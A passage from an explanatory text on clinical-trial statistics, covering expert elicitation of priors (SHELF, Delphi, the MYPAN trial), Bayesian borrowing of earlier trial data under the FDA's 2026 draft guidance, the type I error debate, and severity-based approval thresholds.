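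Of the treatment studies that Entwistle and colleagues reviewed, 20% led to human trials. The reviewers could trace the outcomes of 83 drugs, and three had won approval as the first of their kind for the use tested in animals. This 3.6% success rate applies only to drugs that had already reached human trials, not to all drugs tested on animals. It is also a strict measure, because it excludes another 29 drugs that had approval for a different use, some of which, such as statins, are valuable medicines.

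### The dispute over failed trials

In July 2026 Filipova and colleagues argued that the long record of failed drugs shows the limits of animal testing. On average, about 77% of the failures they reviewed had biological causes, such as toxicity or lack of benefit, which companies usually check for in animals first. Groenen objected in a letter, and Filipova and colleagues replied in September.

According to their answer, Groenen thinks they confused where drugs fail with why. A drug may fail to help patients because its developers chose the wrong biological target, dose or patients. He argues that replacing animals with human cells wouldn't solve this because researchers still wouldn't know which target matters in the disease. He also suggests that failure rates have stayed high because companies now abandon weak drugs sooner, regulators demand more, and the remaining diseases are harder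 to treat.

Filipova and colleagues reply that they never called animal models the root cause of failure and didn't measure how well animal tests predict human results. They also say Groenen's sources don't show that developers' decisions explain most failures. In their view, human cells can help researchers choose better targets because using them avoids differences between species.

Both sides discuss AstraZeneca, which raised its success rate from 4% to 19% after changing how it develops drugs. The company improved its choice of targets and patients, its safety tests and its use of human tissue, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from relying less on animals, if the company did rely less on them.

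Groenen is right that the 77% figure can't show how many failures are due to animal tests. But when a drug helps animals and not people, the animal result was still a wrong prediction, even if the developers also chose a poor target. Many drugs that later failed had probably passed non-animal tests as well as animal ones. EARA's *Industry survey challenges the 90% failure rate of animal tests* reports that 73% of 45 drug companies used non-animal methods to check targets, and 58% used them to judge whether a drug might work.

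EARA promotes animal research, while several of Filipova's co-authors belong to groups that oppose it or work for companies developing alternatives. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by running both kinds of test on the same drugs and recording the predictions before human trials begin. Even that would leave out the drugs that companies dropped, unless the companies agreed to let some of the less dangerous ones go on to human trials.

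## Turning expert judgement into probabilities

Some fatal diseases are so rare that researchers have few past drugs to compare and no animal that develops the disease as people do. The doctors who treat these diseases may still know how quickly patients decline or how well a related drug worked. Elicitation is a structured procedure for turning such knowledge into a probability distribution. This distribution can serve as the prior for a trial, and it matters most when the trial is small.

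*Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 publications on elicitation for clinical trials. More than half used some version of the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a set of instructions, forms and software.

### Asking one expert

To find out what specialists think of the man's drug before its trial begins, researchers need to ask about something doctors can observe, since few doctors think in logarithms of hazard ratios. They might ask what percentage of patients would survive two years on the drug if 50% survive two years without it.

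Common protocols recommend four to ten experts, because larger groups are hard to manage. The researchers send every expert the same evidence, including earlier trials, animal studies and the base rate for similar drugs. A statistician then explains the method with a practice question. Without training, experts may misread the questions or rely on the studies they happen to remember, but only 22 of the 41 publications reported any training.

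Each expert then answers alone. In *Pain score distribution*, a study of elbow surgery that used SHELF, experts first gave the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median and quartiles. For the man's drug, one expert might set the limits at 35% and 80%, and the median at 58% if she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below that. Quartiles of 52% and 64% would mean she sees a one-in-four chance that the figure is below 52% and the same chance that it is above 64%.

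An expert could instead place 20 chips in bins marked with ranges of survival, with each chip representing a 5% probability. If survival without the drug is 50%, placing four chips below 50% would mean a 20% chance that the drug reduces survival. Many experts find this easier, but their answers can depend on how the researchers drew the bins.

The statistician next fits a curve to the expert's answers. In a normal distribution the quartiles are 1.35 standard deviations apart, so a gap of 12 points between hers implies a standard deviation of 8.9 points. The curve gives an 18% chance that survival on the drug is below 50%, and a 5% chance that it is below 43%. If she thinks either figure is wrong, she can change her answers. A lopsided curve may fit her beliefs better. Morgan and colleagues note that some experts think they must give symmetrical answers because their statistics courses always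 used normal distributions.

Another check is the effective sample size, the number of patients whose results would justify as much certainty as she has expressed. For a survival rate p, it is roughly

effective sample size = p(1 − p) ÷ (standard deviation)²

which here is 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 0.089², or about 31 patients. If she has never seen anyone take the drug, she may decide that she was too sure.

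### Combining several experts

In SHELF, the experts meet to explain their answers and then agree on one distribution, which is not supposed to be just a midpoint between their views. *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects*, a European food safety assessment, describes the goal as working out what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Talking helps experts correct misunderstandings and learn from other specialties, but a confident or senior person can dominate the group.

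The Delphi method collects expert judgements without a meeting. Experts answer a questionnaire, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over one or more further rounds. The researchers then combine the results mathematically. Anonymity reduces social pressure, according to *Conceptual framework for task shifting and task sharing*. But nobody may notice if an expert misunderstands a question, and Morgan and colleagues found that people filling in questionnaires alone sometimes answer on the wrong scale.

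Cooke's method tests experts by asking them, along with the real questions, some whose answers the researchers already know. Experts get more weight if their ranges contain the truth about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be useful. Suppose one expert gives a drug a 40% chance of working and another gives it 10%. With equal weights, the estimate is 25%. If the more doubtful expert earns 90% of the weight, the estimate falls to 13%, just below the 14% break-even chance in the earlier example.

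Weighting experts by their answers to test questions assumes that those who do well on the test will also do well on the real question. For a rare disease, relevant test questions with known answers can be hard to find. Most studies that average opinions therefore weight everyone equally, which tends to give a well-calibrated but rather vague prior.

### The MYPAN trial

Polyarteritis nodosa, an inflammation of the blood vessels, affects about one child in a million. Almost everyone with it dies without treatment, but only about 4% of children die when given strong drugs that suppress the immune system. The standard drug, cyclophosphamide, can cause infertility and cancer. The MYPAN trial was meant to find out whether mycophenolate mofetil (MMF), which is less toxic, works nearly as well.

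According to *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion* (Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues, 2015), a conventional trial would have needed 513 children in each group and taken well over 30 years. The researchers planned instead to recruit 40 children in total and combine their results with a prior based on the opinions of 15 specialists, who met for two days. For practice, the specialists guessed the share of pink blocks in a jar of pink and black ones, then watched their estimates change as volunteers drew samples.

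Each specialist answered the real questions alone and went over the answers with a statistician. They then explained their views to the group, starting with the people whose answers were most extreme. One thought there was a 63% chance that MMF was the better drug, while another put it at 10%. After a night to think it over, most of them accepted these answers:

| Question | Agreed answer |
|---|---|
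| What share of children go into remission within six months on cyclophosphamide? | 70% |
| What rate are you 75% sure that the true share exceeds? | 50% |
| What is the chance that the remission rate is higher on MMF? | 30% |
| What is the chance that it is more than 10 points higher on cyclophosphamide? | 30% |

*Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* explains how the researchers turned these numbers into a prior. The answers about cyclophosphamide alone determine a curve that peaks at 70%, with a 90% chance that the true rate is between 30% and 91%. The answers comparing the drugs determine a normal distribution for

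log odds ratio = ln(odds of remission on MMF ÷ odds of remission on cyclophosphamide)

with a mean of −0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of zero means that the drugs are equally good. This distribution gives a 30% chance of a value above zero, which matches the experts' view that MMF had a 30% chance of being better.

The experts were much surer about the difference between the drugs than about how well either one worked. Their opinion of cyclophosphamide's remission rate was equivalent to data from only 5 patients, but their opinion of the difference was equivalent to data from 39 patients on each drug, almost twice the 20 children per group that the trial was supposed to recruit. They had been even surer at first, but became less certain when they saw the effective sample size.

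The researchers also had unpublished results from MYCYC, a trial of the same two drugs in 140 people, mostly adults, with a related disease. They asked the experts how relevant the trial was before showing them its results, so that nobody could dismiss it because they disliked the results. Adding the MYCYC data, with its weight heavily reduced, raised the amount of information in the prior about the difference between the drugs to the equivalent of 48 patients on each drug.

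MYPAN itself recruited only 11 children, as *Mycophenolate Mofetil Versus Cyclophosphamide for Remission Induction in Childhood Polyarteritis Nodosa* reports.

| Remission within six months | MMF | Cyclophosphamide |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, including MYCYC (most likely rate) | 71% | 74% |
| Trial result | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Posterior estimate | 71% | 75% |

The trial hardly changed the estimates. About nine-tenths of the information on the difference between the drugs came from the prior, and most of that was opinion. The researchers concluded that the two drugs have similar remission rates, which is nearly what the experts believed at the start. That may still be the best available estimate, but a doctor who takes it as evidence from the trial that the experts were right would be counting their opinion twice.

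### Comparing forecasts with results

A prior based on opinion is only as good as the experts' judgement. Researchers have tested that judgement by asking for forecasts of trials and waiting for the results. They often score the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the trial succeeds and 0 if it fails. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the trial succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

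*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) asked the people leading 4,443 trials to forecast their trials' results. Only 740 replied, and 104 of their trials had a main result in time for the analysis. The average forecast was a 60% chance of success, but 43% of the trials succeeded. The Brier score was 0.25, so the forecasts were no more accurate than forecasting 50% for every trial.

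The forecasts still helped distinguish trials that would succeed from those that would not. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful trial, the successful one had the higher forecast about three times in four. A simple correction that keeps the ranking is to halve the odds of each forecast. This would lower a forecast of 60%, the average, to 43%, and a forecast of 80% to 67%.

Trial leaders were even more optimistic about practical matters. On average they estimated a 79% chance of recruiting enough patients and a 72% chance of finishing on time, but 43% of trials recruited enough and 13% finished on time. A regulator waiting for a trial should probably expect it to take longer than the trial's leader predicts.

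Experts' ranges can also be too narrow. In *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response* (2020), 71 neurology experts forecast the results of one trial each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and ALS. Their 95% ranges should almost always have contained the result, but only 44% of the experts gave ranges that did. The experts' averaged forecasts were about as accurate as a noncommittal forecast for multiple sclerosis and ALS, and much less accurate for stroke. With only three trials, though, one surprising result could make a whole group of experts look inaccurate.

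A larger study was more encouraging. Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, collected 1,217 forecasts of 25 trials from 148 cancer specialists. Half of the specialists, chosen at random, first trained by forecasting five finished trials and learning how accurate they had been. The training made no clear difference (Brier scores were 0.21 with it and 0.22 without), but both groups did better than if they had always said 50%. Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin (2023), in *Predicting clinical trial results*, reviewed five such studies and concluded that individual experts are often uninformative, while combined forecasts are often somewhat informative.

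An expert can also judge a drug correctly but misjudge its trial's chance of success. If she is 70% sure that the man's drug works, she should give his hundred-patient trial only about a 20% chance of success, because a trial that small would probably miss a real benefit. Some experts who seem too hopeful about drugs may just be forgetting how often small trials fail.

### Reducing bias

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. If a researcher asks for the chance that a remission rate is between 60% and 80%, the expert may assume that the true rate is somewhere in that range. The MYPAN researchers avoided this by asking experts to supply their own numbers. Published results can also be anchors, because experts may treat the elicitation as a test of whether they can match the studies they were sent. Some researchers tell experts that their views may differ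 from those results. Morgan and colleagues still recommend sharing the evidence. They are probably right, since experts who haven't read it will be anchored to something else.

Effective sample sizes help reduce overconfidence, as they did in MYPAN. Researchers can also widen the experts' ranges. For the man's drug, doubling the standard deviation of the expert's curve would raise the estimated chance of shortened survival from 18% to 33%. How much to widen a range is uncertain, because the past errors used as a guide may come from different experts and diseases.

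Experts may also be too hopeful about their own field. If they start from a base rate, they have to explain why this drug should do better than similar ones. Another remedy is to ask people outside the project. Since 1997, Eli Lilly has had an independent board estimate its drugs' chances of success, according to *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025). But in the neurology study, independent experts were about as accurate as those working on the trials, so excluding insiders could lose knowledge without improving the forecasts.

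Financial interests are harder to deal with, because declaring them doesn't correct the estimate. It helps to repeat the calculation without the experts who have something to gain. Suppose two of five experts are paid to advise the company and give its drug a 60% chance of working, while the other three give it 5%. The average is 27%, well above a break-even chance of 14%. Without the two advisers it is 5%, so the case for the drug depends entirely on their estimates.

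*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) recommends documenting how researchers combined experts' opinions and checking whether a trial's conclusion would change under other elicited priors. Most examples in the FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), use data from other trials or patients, which reviewers can check more easily than an opinion.

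### When experts disagree

Two common ways of averaging whole distributions can give very different answers. A linear pool averages the probabilities that experts give to each possible effect. A logarithmic pool multiplies those probabilities, takes a root, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose an optimist thinks a drug adds 12 months of life and a pessimist thinks it takes away 4, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 2 months.

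| | Average effect (months) | Chance that the drug shortens life |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | +12 | Almost 0% |
| Pessimist | −4 | 98% |
| Linear pool | +4 | 49% |
| Logarithmic pool | +4 | 2% |

The logarithmic pool makes a gain of about 4 months look nearly certain, although both experts consider that very unlikely. The linear pool keeps both experts' predictions as possibilities. A patient who wants only the longest average survival would take the drug under either pool. But a cautious regulator might refuse it under the linear pool, which gives a 49% chance that it shortens life, and approve it under the logarithmic pool, which gives a 2% chance. The linear pool also shows the value of finding out which expert is right, since patients could then avoid the drug if the pessimist is right.

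Researchers can check for this problem before combining experts' distributions. The software package *bayprior* (2026) measures how much two distributions overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. The optimist and pessimist would score 0.0003. If they expected gains of 6 and 4 months instead, they would score 0.88, and either pool would be a fair summary.

Averaging single best guesses hides even more. If nine experts expect a drug to add 3 months and one expects 60, the average is 8.7 months, which none of them believes. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* finds that extreme errors are common enough in expert forecasts that such averages may never settle on a stable value, however researchers weight the forecasts. The median, 3 months, ignores the possibility that the hopeful expert knows something the others don't.

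Disagreement among experts matters only if it would change the decision. If three experts give a drug a 20%, 40% and 60% chance of working, and the break-even chance is 14%, all three would take it. If they say 5%, 8% and 50%, the average is 21%, which is above break-even even though two of the three would refuse the drug. A regulator should then see the separate estimates and the reasons for them. Some researchers divide experts into optimists and pessimists and analyse the trial once with each group's prior. Morgan and colleagues object that the two analyses could conflict, but a conflict would show that the trial hasn't settled the question, which a single averaged prior would conceal.

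Agreement can be misleading too, because experts often rely on the same few cases. *Defining consensus opinion to develop randomised controlled trials in rare diseases* describes a 2016 meeting, modelled on MYPAN's, about two drugs for a rare bone disease in children. The experts' briefing drew on records of 11 children who had taken one of the drugs and 11 who had taken the other or a similar one. However many experts agree, they have seen evidence from only those 22 treated children and any patients of their own.

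Experts may also disagree because they treat different patients. If one doctor sees mostly fast-declining infants and another sees mostly teenagers, the researchers should ask both again about each group separately.

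## Combining earlier evidence with results from a small trial

Researchers can learn more from a small trial by combining its result with earlier evidence from similar drugs, animals or experts. Suppose they follow the hundred patients in the man's trial until 64 have died, and the hazard ratio is 0.61. The trial succeeds by the usual test, because a useless drug would do at least this well only 2.3% of the time.

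Statisticians work with the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio because its chance errors roughly follow a normal distribution. It is 0 if the drug has no effect and negative if the drug helps. The trial's estimate is −0.5, with a standard error of √(4 ÷ 64), or 0.25. Suppose the researchers' prior distribution for the log hazard ratio has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. This means that before the trial, they thought the drug was as likely to harm as to help and were 95% sure that its hazard ratio was between 0.68 and 1.48.

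The posterior mean is a weighted average of the two, in which each weight is 1 ÷ (standard deviation)². The prior's weight is 1 ÷ 0.2², or 25, and the trial's is 1 ÷ 0.25², or 16:

posterior mean = (25 × 0 + 16 × −0.5) ÷ (25 + 16) = −0.195

Sokolova and colleagues note that the weights are added together. Here they total 41, so the posterior standard deviation is 1 ÷ √41, or 0.156. The posterior mean of −0.195 corresponds to a hazard ratio of 0.82. Zero, which represents no effect, is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, so there is an 89% chance that the drug has any benefit. The expected gain in median survival falls from about 16 months to 5.

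The estimate moved so far because the researchers in effect added about 156 imaginary patients, for whom the drug did nothing, to the 100 real ones. This effective sample size comes from the standard deviation of 0.2, which is what a trial with 100 deaths would give. At the death rate in the man's trial, 100 deaths would take about 156 patients.

### How much the prior matters

The table repeats the calculation with a sceptical prior, which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, and an optimistic one, which has a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

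| Prior | Hazard ratio expected beforehand | Equivalent patients | Hazard ratio after the trial | Chance of any benefit | Gain in median survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (trial alone) | – | 0 | 0.61 | 97.7% | 16 months |
| Original | 1.00 | 156 | 0.82 | 89% | 5 months |
| Sceptical | 1.00 | 625 | 0.93 | 77% | 2 months |
| Optimistic | 0.74 | 156 | 0.69 | 99% | 11 months |

If the man considers the side effects as bad as losing two months of life, the drug is worth taking under every prior except the sceptical one. But a regulator that required a 97.5% chance of benefit would approve the drug only if it relied on the trial alone or combined the trial with the optimistic prior.

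A high chance of "any benefit" can also be misleading, because the benefit might be only a few days. Under the original prior, there is only a 43% chance that the true hazard ratio is below 0.80, which would mean a benefit of at least six months.

The sceptical prior carries as much weight as data from 625 patients, so researchers need good reasons to use it. The FDA suggests that sceptical priors may be appropriate when several closely related drugs have failed, or when a new drug is unlikely to be much better than an existing one. It adds that they have not been standard practice.

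Leaving out prior information means treating enormous effects as plausible. Sokolova and colleagues calculate that if researchers consider every response rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, both with and without the drug, the difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points. Drugs that reach phase 3 typically change a patient's risk by only a few percentage points.

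### Borrowing from earlier trials

Borrowing means including data from earlier or related studies in the analysis of a new trial. Researchers usually give the earlier data less than full weight, because the patients, their care or the dose may have been different.

The simplest method is the power prior. Researchers calculate how probable the earlier data would be under each possible effect of the drug, then raise those probabilities to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 counts each earlier patient as a full patient, and a power of 0 ignores them. Suppose an earlier trial of the man's drug in a related disease had 100 deaths and a hazard ratio of 0.67 (a log hazard ratio of −0.4). Its full weight would be 25. A power of 0.5 reduces that to 12.5, equivalent to 50 deaths or about 78 patients. Adding the new trial gives a hazard ratio of 0.63 and a 99.3% chance of benefit.

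Someone has to choose the power, and there is often no obvious right value. It also stays the same whatever the new trial finds.

When there are several earlier trials, researchers can use the differences between them to set the discount. This produces a meta-analytic predictive prior. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, describe the underlying idea, which is to treat the drug's effect in each trial as a random draw from a population of possible effects. Suppose four trials in related diseases had 100 deaths each, with an average log hazard ratio of −0.4, and the true effects vary between diseases with a standard deviation of 0.15. The calculation then has four steps:

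1. Each trial's result has a variance of 0.2² from chance and 0.15² from real differences between diseases, or 0.0625 in total.
2. The average of four such results has a variance of 0.0625 ÷ 4, or 0.0156.
3. The man's disease will differ from that average too, so researchers add 0.15² again. This gives 0.0381, or a standard deviation of 0.195.
4. A trial would need 4 ÷ 0.0381, or 105, deaths to be equally informative.

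The 400 deaths in the earlier trials therefore count as only 105 deaths, or about 164 patients. Any number of earlier trials would count as at most 178 deaths, because they could not remove the uncertainty about how the man's disease differs from the others. If the drug worked equally well in every disease, all 400 deaths would count. Four trials are too few to measure the variation between diseases well, so in practice researchers also allow for uncertainty about the 0.15 used for that variation, which makes the prior weaker.

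### When the trial contradicts the prior

Prior-data conflict occurs when a trial's result would be surprising if the prior were right. If the man's trial had instead found a hazard ratio of 1.35, combining that result with the meta-analytic prior would still give the drug an 81% chance of helping. Few doctors would want to give patients that estimate after a trial in which those on the drug died at a higher rate.

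A robust mixture reduces this problem by allowing for the possibility that the borrowed data are irrelevant, as the earlier calculation with dogs did. Suppose researchers give 50% weight to the meta-analytic prior and 50% to a vague one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then update the weights by Bayes' rule after the trial. If the trial finds a hazard ratio of 0.61, the weight on the meta-analytic prior rises to 78%, because that result is about 3.5 times as probable under it as under the vague prior. If the trial finds 1.35, the weight falls to 23%, because that result is less than a third as probable under the meta-analytic prior as under the vague one.

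The table shows the estimated hazard ratio and the chance of benefit for both results.

| Prior | Trial finds 0.61 | Trial finds 1.35 |
|---|---|---|
| None (trial alone) | 0.61, 97.7% | 1.35, 12% |
| Power prior, one earlier trial at half weight | 0.63, 99.3% | 0.99, 51% |
| Meta-analytic predictive prior, four trials | 0.65, 99.8% | 0.87, 81% |
| Robust mixture | 0.64, 99.2% | 1.21, 28% |

The mixture does almost as well as the full meta-analytic prior when the trial agrees with the earlier evidence, and its estimate stays much closer to the trial's result when the two conflict. As with the dogs, the answer depends on the starting weight. If researchers had begun 80% sure that the earlier trials were relevant, the chance of benefit after the bad result would be 50% instead of 28%.

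The mixture also can't detect a mild conflict between the earlier evidence and a small trial. If the trial's result were 0.82, the meta-analytic prior would keep a weight of 73%, even though a useless drug could easily produce that result by chance.

A mixture's effective sample size changes with the data. Before the trial, its overall variance is equivalent to having information from only 7 deaths, or about 11 patients. If the trial's result is 0.61, the mixture adds as much certainty as 97 extra patients would. If the result is 1.35, using the mixture reduces certainty as much as removing 23 patients from the trial would, because it is unclear which source to believe. The FDA therefore recommends that sponsors calculate the effective sample size for the whole range of plausible results before the trial, and again afterward.

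### Borrowing control patients

Researchers can also borrow data on earlier patients who got the usual care, which lets them give the new drug to more of the people in a trial. Suppose they have data on 90 such patients and count each as a third of a patient. This adds the equivalent of 30 people to the control group. A trial of 60 could then give the drug to 45 people and the usual care to 15, and the borrowed data would bring the control group up to the equivalent of 45.

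Adding earlier patients to the control group exposes the trial to the same problems as any other external control. If better care has raised two-year survival to 60% since those patients were treated, survival in the combined control group will average about 53%, and a useless drug will seem to improve survival by seven percentage points. The 15 current controls provide some protection, since researchers can compare them with the earlier patients and give the earlier data less weight if the two groups differ.

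This problem arises in two platform trials, GBM AGILE for the brain cancer glioblastoma and Precision Promise for pancreatic cancer. In a platform trial, drugs join and leave over several years and share a control group. According to the FDA, the researchers want to use controls who enrolled before a given drug joined, with a Bayesian model that tries to adjust for changes in outcomes over time.

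### What the FDA asks of sponsors

The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance asks a sponsor to show why borrowing is necessary and why the borrowed data are relevant. The sponsor should search for all the relevant evidence, including evidence against the drug, and explain why it left any source out. Otherwise it could build a prior from only the most favourable studies. The agency also suggests it can help to decide how much to borrow before anyone on the team has seen the studies' results.

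The agency prefers records of individual patients, which let reviewers check whether the earlier patients resemble the new ones. It also considers it safer to borrow from randomised comparisons than from control groups alone.

Discounting earlier evidence is especially important when researchers borrow from adult trials for a trial in children. Suppose adult trials with 400 deaths found a hazard ratio of 0.74. If researchers counted those data in full, a children's trial with 64 deaths and a hazard ratio of 1.35 would still leave a 99% chance that the drug helps children. No plausible result from the children's trial could change the conclusion. The FDA recommends keeping the prior centred on a similar benefit but making it more uncertain.

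For the success criterion, the FDA suggests a rule of the form

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that would count as a benefit, and c is the probability required. Under the original prior, the man's trial gives 89% if a is zero, but only 43% if a is a 20% reduction in the death rate. Sponsors can set these numbers in three ways:

- They can choose c so that a useless drug passes no more than 2.5% of the time. The FDA considers this suitable mainly for uninformative priors and complex designs that don't borrow.
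- If the prior is a fair summary of the evidence, they can interpret the posterior probability directly. A 98% chance that the drug works means a 2% chance that it doesn't, and the sponsor and the agency decide whether that is low enough.
- They can choose the numbers that minimise the expected loss from wrong decisions.

Sponsors also have to show how the design is likely to perform, usually by simulating many trials. For a design with a fixed type I error rate, they report that rate and the power. For other designs, they can report how often the trial would succeed, on average across the effects the prior allows, and how often the conclusion of a successful trial would be correct. The FDA wants them to draw the simulated drugs' true effects from pessimistic priors as well as the planned one, and to include the possibility that the drug does nothing. Sponsors should submit their code and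 compare the design with simpler ones.

After the trial, the sponsor should repeat the analysis, borrowing more and less from the earlier evidence, so that reviewers can see whether the drug succeeds only with the sponsor's preferred prior.

The guidance is still marked as a draft and not for implementation, and even a final version would not be legally binding. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that most public comments were favourable. Two industry groups, PhRMA and BIO, worried that the paperwork could discourage companies from using Bayesian methods. BIO also asked the agency to clarify when it expects control of type I error. The American Academy of Pediatrics wanted the guidance to distinguish teenagers, for whom adult data may be quite relevant, from younger children.

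### A product approved with borrowed data

The FDA's main example of borrowing from an earlier trial is REBYOTA, a product made from donated stool that helps prevent repeated infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. Its phase 3 trial randomly assigned patients to REBYOTA or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who got which. The main analysis used a Bayesian model to add data from an earlier placebo-controlled phase 2 trial of the product. The FDA says this analysis supported the product's effectiveness, and approved REBYOTA in 2022.

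Borrowing evidence from the earlier trial was relatively safe because both trials tested the same product for the same purpose and each had its own placebo group. This example is weaker support for borrowing across different diseases or from old patient records, which researchers studying a very rare fatal disease may have to do.

The FDA has also considered data borrowed from adults when reviewing two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, for children. Reviewers accepted that the disease was similar enough in children and adults to justify borrowing, although it progresses differently. The borrowing was only part of the supporting analysis.

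### Should regulators control type I error?

Borrowing favourable data makes it easier for any drug to pass, including a useless one. The next table shows how often a drug would reach at least a 97.5% probability of benefit in the man's hundred-patient trial, using the same priors as before.

| Analysis | Useless drug passes | Drug with a hazard ratio of 0.70 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | 2.5% | 30% |
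| Robust mixture | 8% | 51% |
| Power prior | 9% | 52% |
| Meta-analytic predictive prior | 29% | 81% |

With the full meta-analytic prior, a trial result of 0.87 is enough for the drug to pass. Without borrowing, the result has to be about 0.61 or lower. A regulator could bring the type I error rate back down to 2.5% by requiring a 99.8% chance of benefit instead of 97.5%. But for a single trial with a fixed prior like this one, the drug would then pass with exactly the same trial results as without borrowing, so the extra power from the earlier evidence would disappear.

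Regulators have commonly required trials to control the type I error rate, even when the analysis used an informative prior based on earlier evidence. Gelman and colleagues call the FDA's new willingness to drop this requirement for such analyses a major break from the past. They argue that the type I error rate loses much of its meaning when earlier evidence already suggests that the drug works, because the rate is calculated by assuming that the drug does nothing.

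The statistician Scott Evans and his co-authors argue that the change threatens the objectivity of clinical trials and could make their results less reliable, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *This Week at FDA*. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician, worries that the agency may be giving researchers an opportunity to massage their results. A company that can choose among several defensible priors has a reason to prefer the one most likely to get its drug approved.

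Defenders reply that a trial should be judged by the chance that a positive result is wrong, not by its type I error rate. Harrell makes this argument in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* and says that this chance can be far higher than 2.5%.

Arjas and Gasbarra (2026) call this chance the false discovery probability and propose, in *Is control of type I error rate needed*, that regulators limit it directly. The regulator would choose its own prior and the highest chance of a mistaken approval it would accept, such as 5%. Researchers would recalculate the probability that the drug is no better than the control during the trial, and stop the trial for success once that probability fell below the limit. The sponsor could use a different, more hopeful prior to decide when to give up.

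This method also lets researchers check the results as often as they like. A useless drug tested against the 2.5% standard at five equally spaced points during a trial would pass at least once about 7% of the time, so conventional designs require stronger results at each check. Arjas and Gasbarra see no need for such a correction, because a posterior probability doesn't depend on how many times someone has looked at the data.

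The defenders are right that the false discovery probability matters more, but its accuracy depends on the prior. Suppose a drug either has a hazard ratio of 0.70 or does nothing, and researchers use the full meta-analytic prior, which gives the drug a 98% chance of helping. If 98% of such drugs do work, fewer than 1% of those that pass will be useless, even with a type I error rate of 29%. But if the earlier trials were misleading and only 10% work, 76% of those that pass will be useless, compared with 43% if researchers had used the small trial alone.

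Letting the regulator choose the prior protects against an overly hopeful company, but the regulator may also be too hopeful or under pressure to approve. Gelman and colleagues propose that researchers state the prior clearly and that readers be able to judge how much it affected the result. They also point out that regulators already use prior information informally. A survey of 912 FDA applications found that the agency's decisions did not consistently cite its earlier reasoning, so a written prior could make approvals easier to check.

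The FDA advises against using the type I error rate to measure how much a sponsor has borrowed from earlier evidence, partly because the rate alone doesn't show that methods such as the robust mixture borrow less when the trial's result is disappointing. But sponsors should still report the rate, even when nobody requires it to be 2.5%. Reviewers can use it to see how often a useless drug would pass if the borrowed evidence turned out to be irrelevant, without having to trust the sponsor's prior.

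For a fatal disease with no good treatment, a regulator might reasonably accept an 8% false-positive rate in return for a much better chance of recognising a drug that works. It should make that choice openly, because a company can get the same leniency by using an optimistic prior, without anyone having agreed to it.

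## Setting the approval threshold by the severity of the disease

A regulator that accepts more false positives for a fatal disease has to decide how many more. One way to decide is Bayesian decision analysis (BDA), which finds the trial size and approval threshold that minimise expected harm to present and future patients. The threshold is the type I error rate, the share of useless drugs that would pass the trial.

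Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated the best approval threshold for 25 leading causes of death in the United States. For pancreatic cancer they got 27.9%, at which more than a quarter of ineffective drugs would be approved. For prostate cancer they got 1.2%, which is stricter than the usual 2.5%.

### The harm from each mistake

In the model, the drug either has one fixed benefit or has no benefit and causes side effects. After the trial, only a wrong decision does harm, and it harms everyone with the disease. The trial itself also does harm. If the drug is useless, the participants who get it suffer its side effects, and if it works, each extra participant delays approval for everyone.

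| | Regulator rejects | Regulator approves | Harm during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug is useless | 0 | N × c₁ | n × c₁ |
| Drug works | N × c₂ | 0 | n × γ × N × c₂ |

N is the number of people with the disease, and n is the number in each of the trial's two groups. Approving a useless drug does c₁ of harm per patient, and rejecting one that works does c₂. The delay factor γ is 0.00004, so the delay from a trial with 1,000 people per group does 4% as much harm as rejecting the drug would.

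For c₂ they use a severity score, calculated from one year's national figures:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease)

A year lived with disability counts as a fraction of a death, and the fraction is larger when the symptoms are worse. It is 0.005 for mild anaemia and 0.519 for terminal cancer without medication. Suppose a disease kills 100 people a year, and the 60 others who have it together lose the equivalent of 20 years of healthy life. Its severity is then (100 + 20) ÷ (100 + 60), or 0.75.

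For c₁, they put the national figures for harm from medical treatment into the same formula and got 0.07, which they use for every drug. They describe this as a worst case because a useless drug may have no side effects. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, so rejecting a good drug for it is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. Prostate cancer has a severity of only 0.05, so approving a useless drug is the slightly worse mistake.

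### Choosing the threshold and the trial size together

If p is the probability that the drug works, α the type I error rate and β the type II error rate, then

expected harm = (1 − p) × c₁ × (N × α + n) + p × c₂ × N × (β + γ × n)

For a trial of a given size, the passing mark for the Z score that minimises this harm is

passing mark = d ÷ 2 − ln(r) ÷ d

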